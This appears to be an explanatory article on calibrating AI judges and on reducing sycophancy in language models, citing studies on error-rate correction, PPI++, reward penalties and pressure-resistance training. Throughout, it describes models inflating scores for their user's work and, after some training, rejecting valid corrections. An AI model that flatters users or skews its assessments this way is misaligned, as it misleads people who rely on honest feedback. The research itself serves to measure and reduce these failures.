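To calibrate a judge, the developer has people score a random sample of the work without seeing the judge's scores, then compares the two sets. If the judge is consistently half a point too generous, the developer subtracts half a point from its scores. For a pass-or-fail judge, the developer corrects the pass rate using the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of good work it passes, and its true negative rate (TNR), the share of bad work it fails. For a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 that passes 30 percent of the work, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 human-scored examples would narrow the 95 percent interval to 10 percentage points.

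The sample has to include examples of the relationship that the developer wants to correct for. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of good essays from anyone, but rejects 80 percent of bad essays by strangers and only 60 percent of bad essays by its user. If half the user's essays are good, the judge accepts 67.5 percent of them. Correcting that figure with the rates measured on strangers' essays gives about 63 percent, so most of the inflation remains. Using the rates measured on the user's essays gives the correct figure of 50 percent.

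*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a borrowed calibration can fail badly. Mistral Large judged biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge was much worse at assessing its answers, with a TPR + TNR − 1 of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen |
|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 points |
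| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 |
| PPI++, calibrated separately | +14.9 |

Sharing the error rates made the result worse than no correction at all. Measuring them separately removed most of the error, but the 95 percent interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ is a different method, which starts from the human scores:

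$$\hat g = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(a_{\text{rest}} - a_{\text{sample}})$$

Here h̄ is the share of the sample that people accept, and the two a terms are the shares that the judge accepts in the rest of the work and in the sample. The weight λ shrinks as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on people's judgments and doesn't become highly unstable. For Gemma, the estimate had the right direction, but the estimated lead was still about 10 points too large.

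Jain and colleagues had more success by estimating all fourteen judges' error rates and all the producers' quality together, using human labels for some of the producers. With labels for five producers, the largest error in estimating an unlabelled one averaged 1.2 points, compared with 15.8 with no labels. Their method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every producer, which may have caused little error because the producers were so similar. For five of the six, the valid share was between 92.8 and 95.4 percent, so guessing 93 percent for each would have been within 2.4 points.

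The task has to match too, because GPT-4o can be lenient when it grades programming feedback and severe when it grades finished code. For customer-service agents, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends testing broadly with simulated customers, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the agents rank differently with people than with simulated customers, the developer shouldn't rely on the simulated ranking.

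### Training a model to be frank

Developers' published rules already ask for honest feedback. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to act as a firm sounding board rather than hand out praise when users want criticism of their work. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks it to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic".

Developers also report sycophancy scores in system cards, the documents that describe how a new model was tested. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 lists a score of 0.052 for the main model and 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). A user can't work out from a general score like this how many points the model would add to her essay's score.

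One way to make a model franker is to change what its training rewards. Papadatos and Freedman trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, then subtracted its score S, multiplied by a weight λ, from the usual reward R:

$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S$$

Using the new reward to choose among comments on poems narrowed the gap between feedback on liked and disliked poems. UltraRM's original reward had widened it.

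Training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models on pairs of replies, one to prefer and one to avoid. In one version, the preferred reply kept a right answer when the user pushed back without evidence. A joint version also taught the model to correct a wrong answer when it received a relevant reference note. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates changed by this many percentage points:

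| Test | Pressure training: gives up right answers | Corrects wrong ones | Joint training: gives up right answers | Corrects wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Arithmetic | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact checking, the model resisted pressure better but lost much of its ability to learn from a correction. Such a judge might keep a student's mark at 6 even after she pointed to a source it had overlooked. Joint training prevented this loss but made the model cave more often in arithmetic. Qwen3 8B already caved rarely, and training it to resist pressure made it cave more on all four tests. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both caving to pressure and accepting corrections, which may be why the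 two are hard to separate.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for this kind of overcorrection on 1,000 questions that models had first answered incorrectly. Three models trained with its method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted 65 to 80 percent of users' valid corrections. Models that had simply learned to distrust users were more likely to reject true information.

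Prompts can have the same side effect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position when the user endorsed it and when a reliable outside source did. The two rates moved together, even when the researchers added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. Asking for more scrutiny can also make a judge too harsh, as Jin and Chen's fullest prompt did to GPT-4o.

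Prompting a simulated customer to be more demanding has had mixed results too. The persona prompt in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* made GPT-5 mini less like real people overall, although its share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human 11 percent. The prompt also asked for frustration after errors, but emotional messages became rarer, falling from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. The gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, averaged across levels of task difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 points, making the simulated customer a worse guide to how the agent would do with people.
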